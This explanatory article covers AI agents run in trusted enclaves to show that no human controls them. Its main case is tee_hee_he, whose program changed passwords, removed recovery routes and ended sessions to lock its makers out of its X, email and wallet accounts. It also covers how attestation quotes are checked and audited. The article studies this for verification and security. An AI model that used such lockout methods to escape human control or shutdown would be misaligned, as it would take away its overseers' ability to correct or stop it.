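# AI agents in trusted enclaves that claim independence from their human operators

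## Why would an AI agent need to prove that no human is controlling it?

An AI agent is a program that sends a language model a description of its situation, carries out the action in the model's reply, and repeats. The action might be a post on a social network or a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet. Since October 2024, some developers, most of them in cryptocurrency projects, have run agents inside trusted enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The agent creates its own wallet keys and account passwords inside the enclave, and its developers present this setup as proof that nobody is secretly acting for it.

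Followers of any public AI account cannot tell from its posts alone whether a model produced them or a person typed them in, and the proof is meant to solve this problem. The same problem applies to the account's transactions on a public ledger, if it has a wallet. The agent's operator (the people who wrote, launched or maintain it) normally knows the password and holds the wallet key, so the operator can post or pay in the agent's name at any time without followers being able to tell.

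Proof that no human controls an AI agent hardly matters for a joke account, but it becomes more important when people buy tokens because of what the account posts, or let the agent manage a fund because they assume a machine won't favour friends.

### Truth Terminal

The X account Truth Terminal turned the question into a financial one. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it on Llama 70B, an openly available language model. It first posted on 17 June 2024, according to a BBC profile that QOSHE reposted as *The AI bot that became a real-life millionaire* (2025). That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke, based on the account's favourite obscene meme. The coin, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, was at one point worth more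 than $1 billion in total.

Truth Terminal read its feed on X and generated replies, but it could not post without Ayrey, who decided what went out. He told the BBC that full autonomy would be easy to set up but "irresponsible". If the model was about to post something horrible, he prompted it for more candidates and tried to choose the one that best represented its intent. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting branches of text and generating completions from them, and said he was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot.

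The money also went through Ayrey. Blockworks reported that when Andreessen offered bitcoin, Ayrey made the address and posted it, and Andreessen later acknowledged that paying Truth Terminal "is equivalent to sending the money to Andy". Tech Policy Press described Ayrey as a proxy who acts for the agent after consulting it. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and promote such agents, presents Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its X account and wallet, but Ayrey, who is better placed to know, contradicts this.

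Ayrey was fairly open about his role, but holders of the coin still tried to guess it from a typo. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* recounts that when the account misspelled "groups" in a post on 20 October 2024, followers concluded that a human must be typing. GOAT lost half its price in a day. It partly recovered after Ayrey attributed the typo to the model's limitations, according to Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*. A typo is poor evidence either way, because language models learn from text full of typos and a person who pastes in a model's output has no reason to add one. On the same day, a user-written note on X, which Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves, correctly stated that the bot writes the posts and its creator curates and publishes them. Holders could have looked this up, though they would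 have had to take Ayrey's word for the details.

A few days later, the blockchain analysis firm Arkham described a more suspicious episode in *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024). A trader bought $7,500 worth of a token called RUSSELL two minutes before Truth Terminal posted a question to the head of the exchange Coinbase about his dog Russell, then sold it over the next two hours for a profit of about $20,000. The trader could have seen the post before it went out or could have been a lucky gambler, and the ledger's record of the purchase and its time is not enough to tell which.

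### Other cases, and how well attested they are

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *VET Your Agent* that agents are autonomous only in name while someone else controls the computer they run on. They mention developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. Their only sources for these incidents are three posts on X from 2024, with no court record or press investigation. For the impersonation, they cite two users, Joyce and Slipstream, who presented evidence from the logging system of a project called raiba ai that its developer had written messages in the AI's name. For the tokens and salaries, they cite a general discussion by a user named Miya Hedge of how attackers and owners can manipulate agents, and a post on Ayrey's account about the Andreessen grant.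 The incidents are believable, since nothing would have prevented them, but they are allegations.

The fund ai16z is better documented. In October 2024 its promoters described it as a venture fund "fully managed" by an AI persona modelled on Andreessen, a description Hu and colleagues repeat. The cryptocurrency news site Protos found that a human developer named Shaw had created and owned ai16z, and that people did the trading for all such funds on the same platform (Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*). The fund's assets had briefly peaked at around $96 million.

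The problem appeared at a much larger scale in 2026. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January, and within days newspapers around the world ran screenshots of its machine religions and anti-human manifestos. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database, which listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners. A person could post as an "agent" with one simple web request (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

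In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to tell which Moltbook agents were acting without human influence. The agents typically wake on a fixed cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a human who prompts it will disrupt that pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

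As support for the method, Li points to a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every owner had to log their agent back in by hand, so the agents that returned early were the ones whose owners were paying attention, and those owners didn't necessarily write the posts. The measure is also easy to fool, because it counts a person who types on a schedule as autonomous. Such statistics can give a rough estimate for a whole population, but they can't show that no human controls a particular account, which is what an agent with a wallet and investors would need to prove.

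### What the platforms offer

Companies that sell tools for building "autonomous agents" have mostly not addressed this issue. Grigor and colleagues reviewed seven platforms and found none whose agents were fully independent of their host, meaning whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs. The host may be the operator or a company that rents out machines.

| Platform | Independent of the host? | Reason |
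|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS | Partly | Experiments with enclaves and with proofs of web traffic; the usual setup requires trust in the host |
| 0G | Partly | A group of machines must agree on the model's output; early stage and costly |
| Olas | Partly | Operators can add a consensus step; few do in practice |
| GAME | No | Operator controls execution |
| Fetch.ai | No | Operator controls execution |
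| SingularityNET | No | Operator controls execution |
| Cainam Ventures | No | Operator controls execution |

The review is brief and comes from people proposing a scheme of their own, so it is likely to be somewhat harsh. Still, its verdict on GAME and the three platforms below it is straightforward, because an operator who controls execution can override the agent. The ElizaOS entry probably matters most, because ElizaOS is the default toolkit for agents in cryptocurrency.

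### The parts of an agent, and who holds them

"Controlling an agent" can mean several things, because an agent is an assembly of parts that different people hold.

| Part | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Produces the text from which each action follows | The company that serves the model online, or the operator if it runs an open model itself |
| Memory | Stores past posts and notes, which the program adds to the model's input | The operator |
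| Control loop | Ordinary code that calls the model, assembles its input and acts on its replies | The operator, and whoever runs the machine |
| Accounts | Let the agent post, send email and so on | The operator, who knows the password, and the platform, which can suspend the account |
| Wallet | Pays and receives cryptocurrency | Whoever has the private key, normally the operator |

A person can interfere through any row of this table. Someone who edits the memory changes what the model writes next without writing a post themselves. Someone with access to the control loop can discard replies until the model produces a convenient one. According to Grigor and colleagues, a dishonest host can swap the model for another, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, or show only a selection of them. Ayrey selected among Truth Terminal's outputs openly and for a defensible reason. Selection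 is also the hardest kind of interference to detect from the posts alone, because the model wrote every published word.

Stopping the agent is even easier. Hu and colleagues point out that the owner, who pays for every call to the model, can stop paying, and that the model's provider can ban the account or retire the model.

People can also influence an agent before it launches, by writing its instructions. On Moltbook, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write plain text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in detail and some loosely. An enclave can show that nobody has changed these instructions since launch, but they may have been a person's script from the start.

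### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. An administrator who inspects the memory of a program running inside it should learn nothing useful. The technology is older than AI agents. Phones use enclaves to check fingerprints and protect keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Some designs, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single program, while others, such as Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine, which suits an agent made of many pieces of software.

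*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists what such hardware provides: a check on the code at launch, isolation while it runs, protected channels for input, and encrypted storage. The list does not include continued operation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues from a group of universities and blockchain firms, separates three properties that a trusted computer may have: integrity (the program ran as written), confidentiality (its secrets stayed inside), and availability (it keeps running). Enclaves offer integrity and confidentiality. Blockchains are strong on availability because many machines run the same program and no single owner can switch it off, whereas an enclave runs on one machine, which can be unplugged.

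Isolation by itself convinces nobody at a distance, because an operator could claim to use an enclave and run the agent on a laptop. The remedy is remote attestation, a procedure by which the enclave proves to an outsider which code it started with and on what kind of hardware. The result is a signed certificate called a quote. Nous Research, the AI company whose staff built the enclave agent tee_hee_he with engineers from Teleport and Flashbots, names four important fields in the quote for Intel's TDX:

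- the measurement, a hash of the entire software image and its starting parameters (a hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one character of the input changes);
- the report data, which the program inside fills in itself, for instance with a public key or an account name;
- the hardware configuration, which shows whether the machine's firmware is up to date with a version known to be secure;
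- the signature chain, which leads back to Intel's public key.

A sceptic first checks the signature chain to confirm that the quote came from genuine Intel hardware, and looks at the firmware entry. The sceptic then builds the software image from the operator's published source code and computes its hash. If the hash matches the measurement in the quote, the enclave loaded the published code.

The report data ties the quote to a particular agent. Suppose the published code writes an account name into that field only after it has changed the account's password. A valid quote containing the name "tee_hee_he" then shows that the code changed that account's password. But someone who has not read the code can learn from the quote only that a program with a certain fingerprint wrote that name.

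### A key made inside, and a promise to forget

If Ayrey had announced in October 2024 that he had forgotten Truth Terminal's password, nobody could have checked. People can't forget at will, as Nous Research observes, and copying a password leaves no trace on the original. So once a person has seen a secret, others can never rule out that a human still has it.

To create a key inside an enclave, the program draws a random number, which becomes the private key, and computes from it the matching public key and the wallet's address. Computing the private key from the public key is not feasible. The program puts the public key in the report data for everyone to see, and it contains no instruction that would send the private key anywhere. No human has ever had the private key, so nobody has to trust a human's promise to forget it.

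This arrangement shifts trust from the operator to the code, which must have no leaks; the measurement, which must match that code; and the hardware, which must protect the secrets stored in it. Outsiders can inspect the code and the measurement, but for the hardware they depend on Intel or another manufacturer, which at least has no stake in what the agent posts.

Wallets are the easy case, because whoever holds a wallet's key controls it. An account on X starts with a password that a person chose, and people can also get in through recovery emails or sessions that are still logged in. To take over the account, an enclave must change the password and close those other ways in.

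### Four claims

Developers tend to sum all this up as "autonomous" or "sovereign". Either word covers at least four claims, and each can be true while the others are false:

- No human can read the agent's secrets, meaning its keys, passwords and access tokens.
- No human can act as the agent, whether by posting or paying in its name or by choosing which of the model's replies go out.
- No human can change the agent's code.
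- No human can stop it.

Someone using a browser that is still logged in can post as the agent even if the password stays secret. Anyone with the right to update the code could release a version that prints out every secret the current one protects. Someone can stop the agent without the password, a logged-in browser or the right to update the code. All four claims were false for Truth Terminal, and Ayrey did not pretend otherwise.

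An agent has operator independence if its makers cannot read its secrets, impersonate it or change its code. A program has execution autonomy if it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. Even a calculator in a well-defended enclave could have execution autonomy, so it doesn't show that a program can decide anything for itself. Nous Research advertised tee_hee_he as provably and fully autonomous, but stated on the same page that the enclave would release the account's credentials to an administrator after seven days and that the team could unplug the machine at any time. It was therefore claiming operator independence for a week, but not that nobody could stop the agent.

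"No human" also covers people other than the agent's makers. The machine's owner, the staff of X and the people at the company that serves the language model all have some control over the agent, and a proof that the operator doesn't control it may not rule out control by any of them.

### Timeline

- **June 2024:** Truth Terminal begins posting on X, with Ayrey choosing and relaying its output.
- **October 2024:** The GOAT token makes Truth Terminal's holdings worth over $1 million, and a typo halves the token's price. The makers of tee_hee_he lock its X account and its wallet inside an enclave.
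- **December 2024:** Spore.fun starts, an experiment in which enclave agents are supposed to earn the cost of their own hosting. Agents marketed as decentralised reach a combined market value of $10 billion, by a figure that Hu and colleagues cite.
- **December 2025:** Grigor and colleagues find no agent platform that is fully independent of its host.
- **January 2026:** Moltbook opens, with no means of telling its agents from people.
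- **August 2026:** Allen and colleagues name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

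## How did the tee_hee_he agent lock out its makers?

The X account tee_hee_he posted the same kind of nonsense as Truth Terminal's account, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), but its makers had arranged to lose access to it. They came from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project of Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain. On 29 October 2024 they started a program on a machine with Intel's TDX and gave it control of an email account and the X account. They then published a TDX quote as evidence that they could not get back in. The program posted every 30 minutes.

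The software ran in dstack, a framework from the enclave company Phala. Dstack runs an ordinary packaged application inside a sealed virtual machine. According to Nous Research, this virtual machine has no administrator login and no remote-access server, so an administrator can stop it but can't look inside or influence it. That protects the agent's code and memory while the program runs. It doesn't by itself secure the email and X accounts, because people had set those up beforehand and knew the passwords.

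### Lending an account to an enclave

The idea of giving an enclave somebody's login is older than AI agents. *TEEvil* (2019) describes a market in which people rent out their online identities. An owner enrols login details in one enclave, and a renter starts a campaign. Another enclave, specific to the website, then logs in through the owner's proxy and carries out the renter's tasks within set policies. The renter uses the account without seeing the password.

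Teleport offered a more playful version for X, suggesting that people lend their accounts to someone with no following, or after losing a bet. In *TEE-enabled Social Games*, Sun, MacArthur and colleagues describe using it for a livestreamed magic show in which audience volunteers' accounts all posted together. At least two members of that team later built tee_hee_he.

Each volunteer approved an app on X, and X issued the app an OAuth token, a revocable credential that lets a program use an account without its password. The show needed only one post per person, but the permission X offered also covered following, unfollowing and unlimited posts. Teleport therefore kept the tokens in an enclave, with a program that would use each one once. A contract on a public blockchain counted the uses so that nobody could use a token twice.

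The volunteers still owned their accounts and could delete the post or withdraw their consent in X's settings. Whoever held the developer account that Teleport had used to register the app could also revoke access and spoil the show. Sun and colleagues call this "partial encumbrance" and considered it enough for a magic show, but they raised the possibility of encumbering the whole account when the stakes were higher. tee_hee_he's makers did this a little later by having the enclave take over the password and remove every other way in that they could think of.

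Sun and colleagues also explain why they needed an enclave rather than cryptography alone. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact about secret data without revealing the data. But whoever produces the proof must have the data, and if the data is a working login, that person can log in. Several parties could each hold a piece of the login (multi-party computation), but outsiders would have to trust them not to collude. An enclave lets a program hold a password that no person has, as long as the hardware works as intended.

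### A key and a database entry

Locking the makers out of the wallet was easy because the program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave, and no support service can issue a replacement.

An X account is an entry in X's database. It records a password, an email address for resetting the password, perhaps a phone number, the apps that hold access tokens, and the browsers that are logged in. A person can get in through any of these, and X can change all of them. Even if a program removes everyone else's access, it keeps the account only as long as X doesn't intervene.

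Nous Research mentions that the agent could instead have signed each post with its wallet key, so that followers could disregard any post without a valid signature. This would have been much less work, and a human who knew the password could not have forged the signature. But that human could still have posted from the account, deleted the agent's posts or shut the agent out, and few people on X would check signatures. The makers wanted followers to be able to trust the account itself.

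### The handover, in order

The program began with the email account, because anyone who can read an X account's mail can reset its password. It ran a browser inside the enclave and asked the makers for the address and password of a mailbox. They could have hosted a mail server in the enclave but chose Cock.li, an email provider that allows accounts without a recovery address and has a password form that is easy to script. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options, then generated a new password and set it. The makers' old password stopped working, and they had no recovery address they could use to reset it.

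Nous Research doesn't mention mail sessions that were already open when the password changed, or rules that forward copies of incoming mail. A human could receive a password-reset email through either one. Changing a Cock.li password may end old sessions, and the code may check for forwarding rules, but an auditor should check both.

Next the program logged in to X, drew another password and set that. This shut out anyone who had only the old password. It then worked through the remaining ways in:

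- It replaced the linked email address with the mailbox it had just secured, so a reset message could no longer go to an address that a human could read.
- It deleted any linked phone number, which closed the same route by text message.
- It disconnected every app, because an app that the makers had approved earlier might hold a token that still allowed it to post.
- It ended all existing sessions, because a browser that someone had left logged in would not need the new password.

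The program could now have kept posting through its browser, but the makers preferred an OAuth token, which gives a program a cleaner interface and is less likely to trigger X's detection of unusual behaviour. To get one, the program opened a page inside the enclave that asked for permission to read, post and send direct messages. It then logged in to X through the browser and approved the request. The account now had one connected app, whose token was in the enclave.

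This step probably gave a human back a little control. X issues tokens to apps that a developer has registered, and the project's instructions, preserved in a software index as Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), list an X developer account among the requirements. They don't identify who kept it. If one of the makers did, that person could have interrupted the agent by cutting off the app, just as at the magic show. But they could not have posted as the agent without the token, and the program would still have had the account's password.

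### Why the quote comes last

The program writes the account's name into the report data of its attestation quote only after changing the password. If it had produced that quote at the start and then crashed on X's login page, the makers would have had a genuine quote naming tee_hee_he and a password that still worked.

The timing of the quote matters a good deal, and Nous Research is a little imprecise about it. It places the quote "immediately after resetting the account password" and says that the agent has exclusive ownership by then, but its own list of steps puts the changes to the email address, phone number, apps and sessions after the password reset. If the program made the quote directly after the reset, the quote would show that those changes were next in the code, not that they succeeded. X might have stopped the script at that point by asking for a text-message code. If the program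 made the quote after those changes, the quote covers them too. The published code determines which order is correct. The OAuth step matters less, since a failure there gives no human any access.

The four fields of the quote that Nous Research considers important also include no date. Phala's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024), published on 30 October, links to the quote, so the handover was complete by then. The agent's first post went out at 3:16 pm Pacific time on the 29th, and by Phala's timeline one of the makers released the code at 7:19 pm. Followers had to trust the makers' claim that the handover came before the posts of those first hours.

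According to ChainCatcher, the agent published its wallet address in its first post. Nous Research mentions only the account's name as being in the attestation's report data. If nothing else was there, the post was followers' only evidence that the wallet belonged to the enclave. A person who posted their own wallet address from the account shortly before the handover would have left the same record. If, as Phala says, the attestation also included a key with which the agent signs, the link may be more direct. There is no sign that the makers exploited this gap, and they could have closed it entirely by putting the wallet address in the report data next to the account name.

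### The seven-day release

The program also contained an instruction to end the lockout. Seven days after launch, on 5 November, it was to print the account credentials to its debug log, the running record of messages that a program writes for its administrator. Nous Research says this was meant to let the makers recover the account or move it to "a new AI owner".

Without a release like this, the makers stood a good chance of losing the account permanently, because they had deliberately removed every means of recovery. Unless the program kept an encrypted copy of the password on disk, a machine failure on the third day would have erased it, and nobody could have logged in again. The release after a week didn't protect against an earlier crash, but it meant that a successful experiment would not end with the account lost.

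During the week they were locked out, tee_hee_he's makers could stop the machine but could not delete its posts. If it had posted something horrible on its second day, the post would have stayed up until X removed it or the week ended. Andy Ayrey, by contrast, could reject anything horrible that Truth Terminal was about to post.

The project's instructions list "irrevocable delegation" as a core requirement and describe it as technically irreversible, but they also list the seven-day recovery as a security feature. The same account can't have both. Nous Research had compared earlier AI accounts to a tightrope walker on a safety rope, and the recovery feature gave its own account a similar rope. But the makers described the release in their announcement, so anyone who read it to the end would have known how long the lockout would last.

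If the hardware worked and the code did what the makers described, the attestation quote supports the claim that every post before the release came from the program, and that no human picked, edited or held back any of them. At one post every half hour, that covers 336 posts.

After the release, Intel's signature on the quote is still valid, the measurement still matches the published image, and the report data still contains the account's name. But the administrator now has the password, so the quote is evidence only about one week in the past. Someone who found the quote in December and checked only the signature and the hash would see nothing wrong, because the time limit is disclosed only in the code and the announcement.

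| What could the makers do? | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Log in and post as the agent | No | Yes |
| Delete the agent's posts | No | Yes |
| Change the program as it ran | No | No, but they could connect the account to a different program |
| Spend from the wallet | No | Only if the program also printed the wallet key |
| Stop the agent | Yes | Yes |

After the release, anyone with the password can delete posts but can't add one with an old date. Any posts that remain from the first week are therefore still the program's work, but later readers can't be sure the record is complete unless somebody saved a copy in time.

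An auditor would want to check the time lock's clock and log. Nous Research doesn't say how the program checked that seven days had passed. Virtual machines often take the time from the computer they run on, and if this one did, the owner of that computer could have set the clock forward and had the password within minutes. The makers also deliberately left the log open so that a human could read the program's output from outside the enclave. Their promise that nobody saw the password during the week depends on the program never having written anything secret there before the deadline, including in an error message.

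### Did the wallet key come out too?

The makers' documents don't make clear whether the program releases the wallet key along with the passwords. Nous Research says that the program prints "account credentials", which most naturally means the passwords, and doesn't mention the key there. Elsewhere it says that the key never leaves the enclave. That assurance is weak because the same passage says that passwords never exist outside the enclave, which stopped being true on the seventh day. The project's instructions mention only a recovery period "for admin access". The code that writes to the log would show whether the key is included.

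If the program printed the key, the administrator has been able to spend the agent's money since 5 November, and a signature made with the key after that date doesn't show who made it. If the program kept the key, a message signed with it on 6 November would still have come from the enclave, even though a human could by then post anything on the X account. But once the machine running the enclave stopped for good, nobody could have spent the money unless the program had stored an encrypted copy of the key somewhere.

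To move to "a new AI owner", the makers could have given the printed passwords to a new enclave, which would have changed them and locked everyone out again. But they would have had no way to transfer an unprinted wallet key, so the new agent would have had to start with an empty wallet.

### What the handover did not cover

The largest omission, which Nous Research openly acknowledges, is that the language model did not run in the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to companies that run models, and the makers say they simply trusted OpenRouter to carry them out faithfully. The quote therefore shows which program posted the text but not which model wrote it.

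Later events suggest that taking this on trust carried some risk. Miller (2026) recounts in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, and that OpenRouter then disconnected three of its providers, apparently including Phala, the company behind dstack. That case involved leaked prompts, whereas tee_hee_he's followers would have worried about altered replies, but both risks depend on the conduct of companies that an agent's makers may never have dealt with.

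The makers also acknowledge that the agent ran on a single machine and that they could unplug it. Phala mentions, though the announcement does not, that the file specifying which application dstack should start also contained API keys and "other secrets", which is why the makers could not publish it in full. People must have obtained those keys and entered them. An API key identifies a customer to a service such as OpenRouter, and the customer can normally cancel it. So tee_hee_he had sole control of its email account, X account and wallet, but it depended on keys that somebody else had supplied.

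### Other enclave agents on X

A developer can put an agent in an enclave without giving up control of its accounts. Phala's *eliza developer guide how to setup twitter cookies authentication* tells operators who use the ElizaOS toolkit to enter the X account's username, password, email address, two-factor secret and session cookies. The enclave should hide these credentials from the owner of the machine, but the operator who entered them still has them. The operator can therefore post in the agent's name even if the agent produces a valid attestation quote.

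*Oyster twitter agent* describes another way to lock out the operator, using an enclave service called Oyster. The operator registers the X account with a disposable mailbox that destroys itself after ten minutes. A language model inside the enclave then operates the browser and resets the password to one based on a key from a separate key service. Marlin's *Twitter Agent Service* also gives instructions for running an "encumbered" X account on Oyster.

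Tee_hee_he's makers locked a permanent mailbox, so the program could still receive a password reset message. The Oyster design uses a disposable mailbox instead. Once it disappears, nobody can recover the account by email, including the agent. The design's safety also depends on the mail service never issuing the same address again, because a stranger who got it could ask X for a new password. However, a deleted mailbox removes the risk from old sessions and forwarding rules.

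### The $TEE token

The makers announced the agent at 4:11 pm Pacific time on 29 October. Thirty-four minutes later, someone created a memecoin called $TEE on Ethereum. ChainCatcher reports that its total value approached $50 million within six hours, then fell to $20 million. Phala puts the peak at $45 million. The agent's X profile and the announcement both disclaimed any connection with a token, the announcement in capital letters.

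Traders looked for a connection anyway. According to ChainCatcher, an X user called fearofdooms observed that the first address to send money to the agent's wallet had also bought $TEE very early and kept most of it. Other traders noticed this too and rushed to buy, presumably because they thought the address belonged to an insider. This is weak evidence of an insider. The agent had published its wallet address about an hour and a half before the token existed, so anyone could have sent it a small sum, including a speculator who wanted to look like an insider.

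Phala took the opposite view and argued that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the agent and the token have no link. This is true only of the program. Anyone who reads the code and checks the attestation quote can confirm that the program has no instruction to create or trade a token, but the quote can't show what the makers did with their own laptops and wallets. Their denial is plausible, though attestation can't verify it. ChainCatcher, which was openly suspicious, found no firmer evidence against them than the wallet address in the opening post and a picture of another memecoin in the announcement.

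The earliest buyers can't have relied on the proof. The token had been trading for more than two and a half hours before the makers released the code, and until then buyers had nothing to compare the quote with.

### After 5 November

The project's instructions still described tee_hee_he as a fully autonomous agent with exclusive control of its X account when Ecosyste.ms last copied them on 7 November, two days after the credentials were due to appear in the log. Somebody had changed the repository earlier that day without changing that description. The announcement also still describes the lockout in the present tense and gives the seven-day limit further down the page.

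The makers did not record in either place what they did with the password. They may have taken the account back, given it to another program, or left the agent posting as before. Even leaving the agent in place would not have preserved the claim, because outsiders can't tell whether an administrator who has the password is using it. To restore the claim, the makers would have had to repeat the whole handover and publish a new quote. Without one, readers can't rule out that a human wrote the account's later posts.

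## How can an outsider check what is running inside the enclave?

The hash in tee_hee_he's attestation quote doesn't show what the program does. A program that emailed its X password to a developer could still produce a valid quote.

A quote is persuasive only if someone links its hash to readable source code and someone reads that code for ways a human could interfere. The linking takes a series of comparisons, and if the checker skips one, a different program could go undetected.

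### From source code to quote

Dstack, the framework that tee_hee_he used, is a convenient example because its parts are public and a security firm has audited it. The checker first needs the commit, the exact version of the source code that the developers used. A link to the repository isn't enough, because its contents may have changed since launch. The checker builds the container image from this commit. The image is a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. The checker then computes the image's hash, or digest. If the build is reproducible, the digest will match that of the image the developers deployed.

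Dstack reads the name of the image from a configuration file, and the quote covers the hash of that file but not the image itself. The file should therefore name the image by its digest. If it uses a tag such as "latest", whoever controls the image library can move the tag to another image. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), done for Phala, reports that dstack accepted such tags. Somebody could have swapped an agent's program, and its quote would still have matched after the next restart. Phala responded by updating its documentation to require digests for production use, so a checker still has to read the file to see whether the developers complied.

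API keys can't go in a public file, so the developer passes them to dstack at launch as encrypted environment variables, which are values a program reads when it starts. The configuration file lists the variables dstack will accept, but the quote doesn't cover their values. zkSecurity found that the host could replace these values, because the encryption key is easy to obtain and dstack didn't check who had sent them. If one of the permitted variables is the address of the language model, the host could connect the agent to a different model without changing the quote. Two other settings files were missing from the measurement. Phala kept that design and documented its reasons.

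The configuration file can also contain a script that runs with full administrative rights before the agent starts. The hash covers this script, so a checker who has the whole file can see it.

The checker then has to examine the virtual machine, because a doctored operating system could read the agent's secrets from inside. Nous Research describes the measurement as one hash of the entire machine image, but Intel's TDX spreads it over five registers, which dstack uses as follows:

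| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The firmware that starts the virtual machine |
| RTMR0 | Further measurements that the firmware makes of itself and its setup |
| RTMR1 | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and its first, temporary file system |
| RTMR2 | The kernel's starting parameters, including the hash of the main file system |
| RTMR3 | The application, including the hash of the configuration file |

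MRTD can't change after launch. Software can add entries to the other four registers but can't erase any. Each starts at zero, and each new entry changes it by this rule, where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ entry)

A checker who has the list of entries can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the quote. A tool called dstack-mr computes the expected values from the machine image, which the developers must have published. It runs on an ordinary computer, so the checker doesn't need TDX hardware.

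A match shows that the machine ran the published image, but that image may have flaws. zkSecurity listed 14 findings, the most serious being that dstack built its firmware in a configuration that trusts the host, which an enclave is supposed to avoid. The production image also included a tool that lets the host run commands inside the machine if the host attaches a certain virtual device. Attaching the device at launch would have changed the measurements. The machine's setup blocked attempts to attach it later, but zkSecurity considered this barrier brittle. Phala replaced the firmware and removed the tool.

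Besides tracing the quote's signature back to Intel, the checker has to confirm that Intel hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain and that the machine wasn't in debug mode. Phala's verification library ignored Intel's revocation lists until the audit, although those lists already included certificates with compromised keys. Some cloud companies check quotes for their customers and return a signed verdict. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Microsoft's service as a proprietary black box, which leaves customers trusting Microsoft's signature instead of Intel's. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a quote is genuine, because someone who has extracted the machine's signing key can forge one.

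Finally, the checker reads the report data field and finds the line in the source code that sets it. In TDX the field holds 64 bytes, enough for an account name or the hash of a public key. If it contains nothing specific to the agent, anyone can copy the quote and present it as evidence about their own service.

### Could anyone check tee_hee_he?

Nous Research's announcement asked readers to audit the source code and the images and compare them with the quote. The stored copy of the announcement still has "TODO" where the links to the quote, the container image and the machine image should be, but all three were available elsewhere. The project's instructions, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, link to the quote and the container image. The day after launch, Phala linked to the quote and the machine image and gave the container image's digest. The missing links were inconvenient, but there is no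 reason to think the makers were hiding anything.

Phala also published a worked check of the agent. It applied the formula above to three log entries (the hashes of the main file system, the configuration file and a certificate), and the result matched the RTMR3 value in the quote. This is the closest thing to a public audit of the agent, but Phala supplied the framework and had an interest in the outcome.

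The configuration file contains API keys, so Phala could not publish it in full. Instead, it produced a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the right hash has a line naming the container image by its digest. The proof covers only that line, but the file also sets the program's startup arguments and environment variables, and files of this kind can also start additional containers. Phala printed part of the file, but outsiders have to trust the people who have it for everything except the one proven line.

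Phala's printout of the quote also shows RTMR1 and RTMR2 as all zeros, so nothing had gone into either register. In the version of dstack that zkSecurity audited seven months later, these registers cover the kernel and its starting parameters. The early version may have recorded these in another register, or the quote may not have covered them at all. Phala doesn't say which. This matters because the operating system itself writes the entries in RTMR3, so a doctored system could write the expected entries and then run something else.

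Phala's article describes the machine image as "not fully reproducible" at the time, which contradicts Nous Research's claim that anybody could download the code and reproduce the measurement. For the container image, the article recommends downloading and inspecting the finished package. Neither Phala nor the project's instructions name the commit from which the makers built the container image. An outsider could therefore identify the package that the configuration file named, but couldn't confirm that it came from the published source code. Inspecting the package directly is possible but laborious, especially for any part written in Rust, the repository's main language, because Rust compiles to machine code that few people can read.

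Phala's check also leaves out the report data, which should contain the account's name, but anyone with the quote can easily fill this gap by decoding that field. Phala's conclusion that anyone can verify "the full supply chain of the code" is too strong, because its own article shows that the link from source code to image was missing.

### Why two builds of the same code differ

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source code gets a result that is identical down to the last bit. Most builds aren't reproducible. Compilers often write the date or the folder path into the program. File systems list files in different orders, and a build script may download whichever version of a library is current that day. Any such difference produces a completely different hash.

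Developers can make a build reproducible by fixing the dates and paths and specifying every dependency by its hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) relies on this method for enclaves that check each other. Each enclave rebuilds the other's software from source and compares the measurements.

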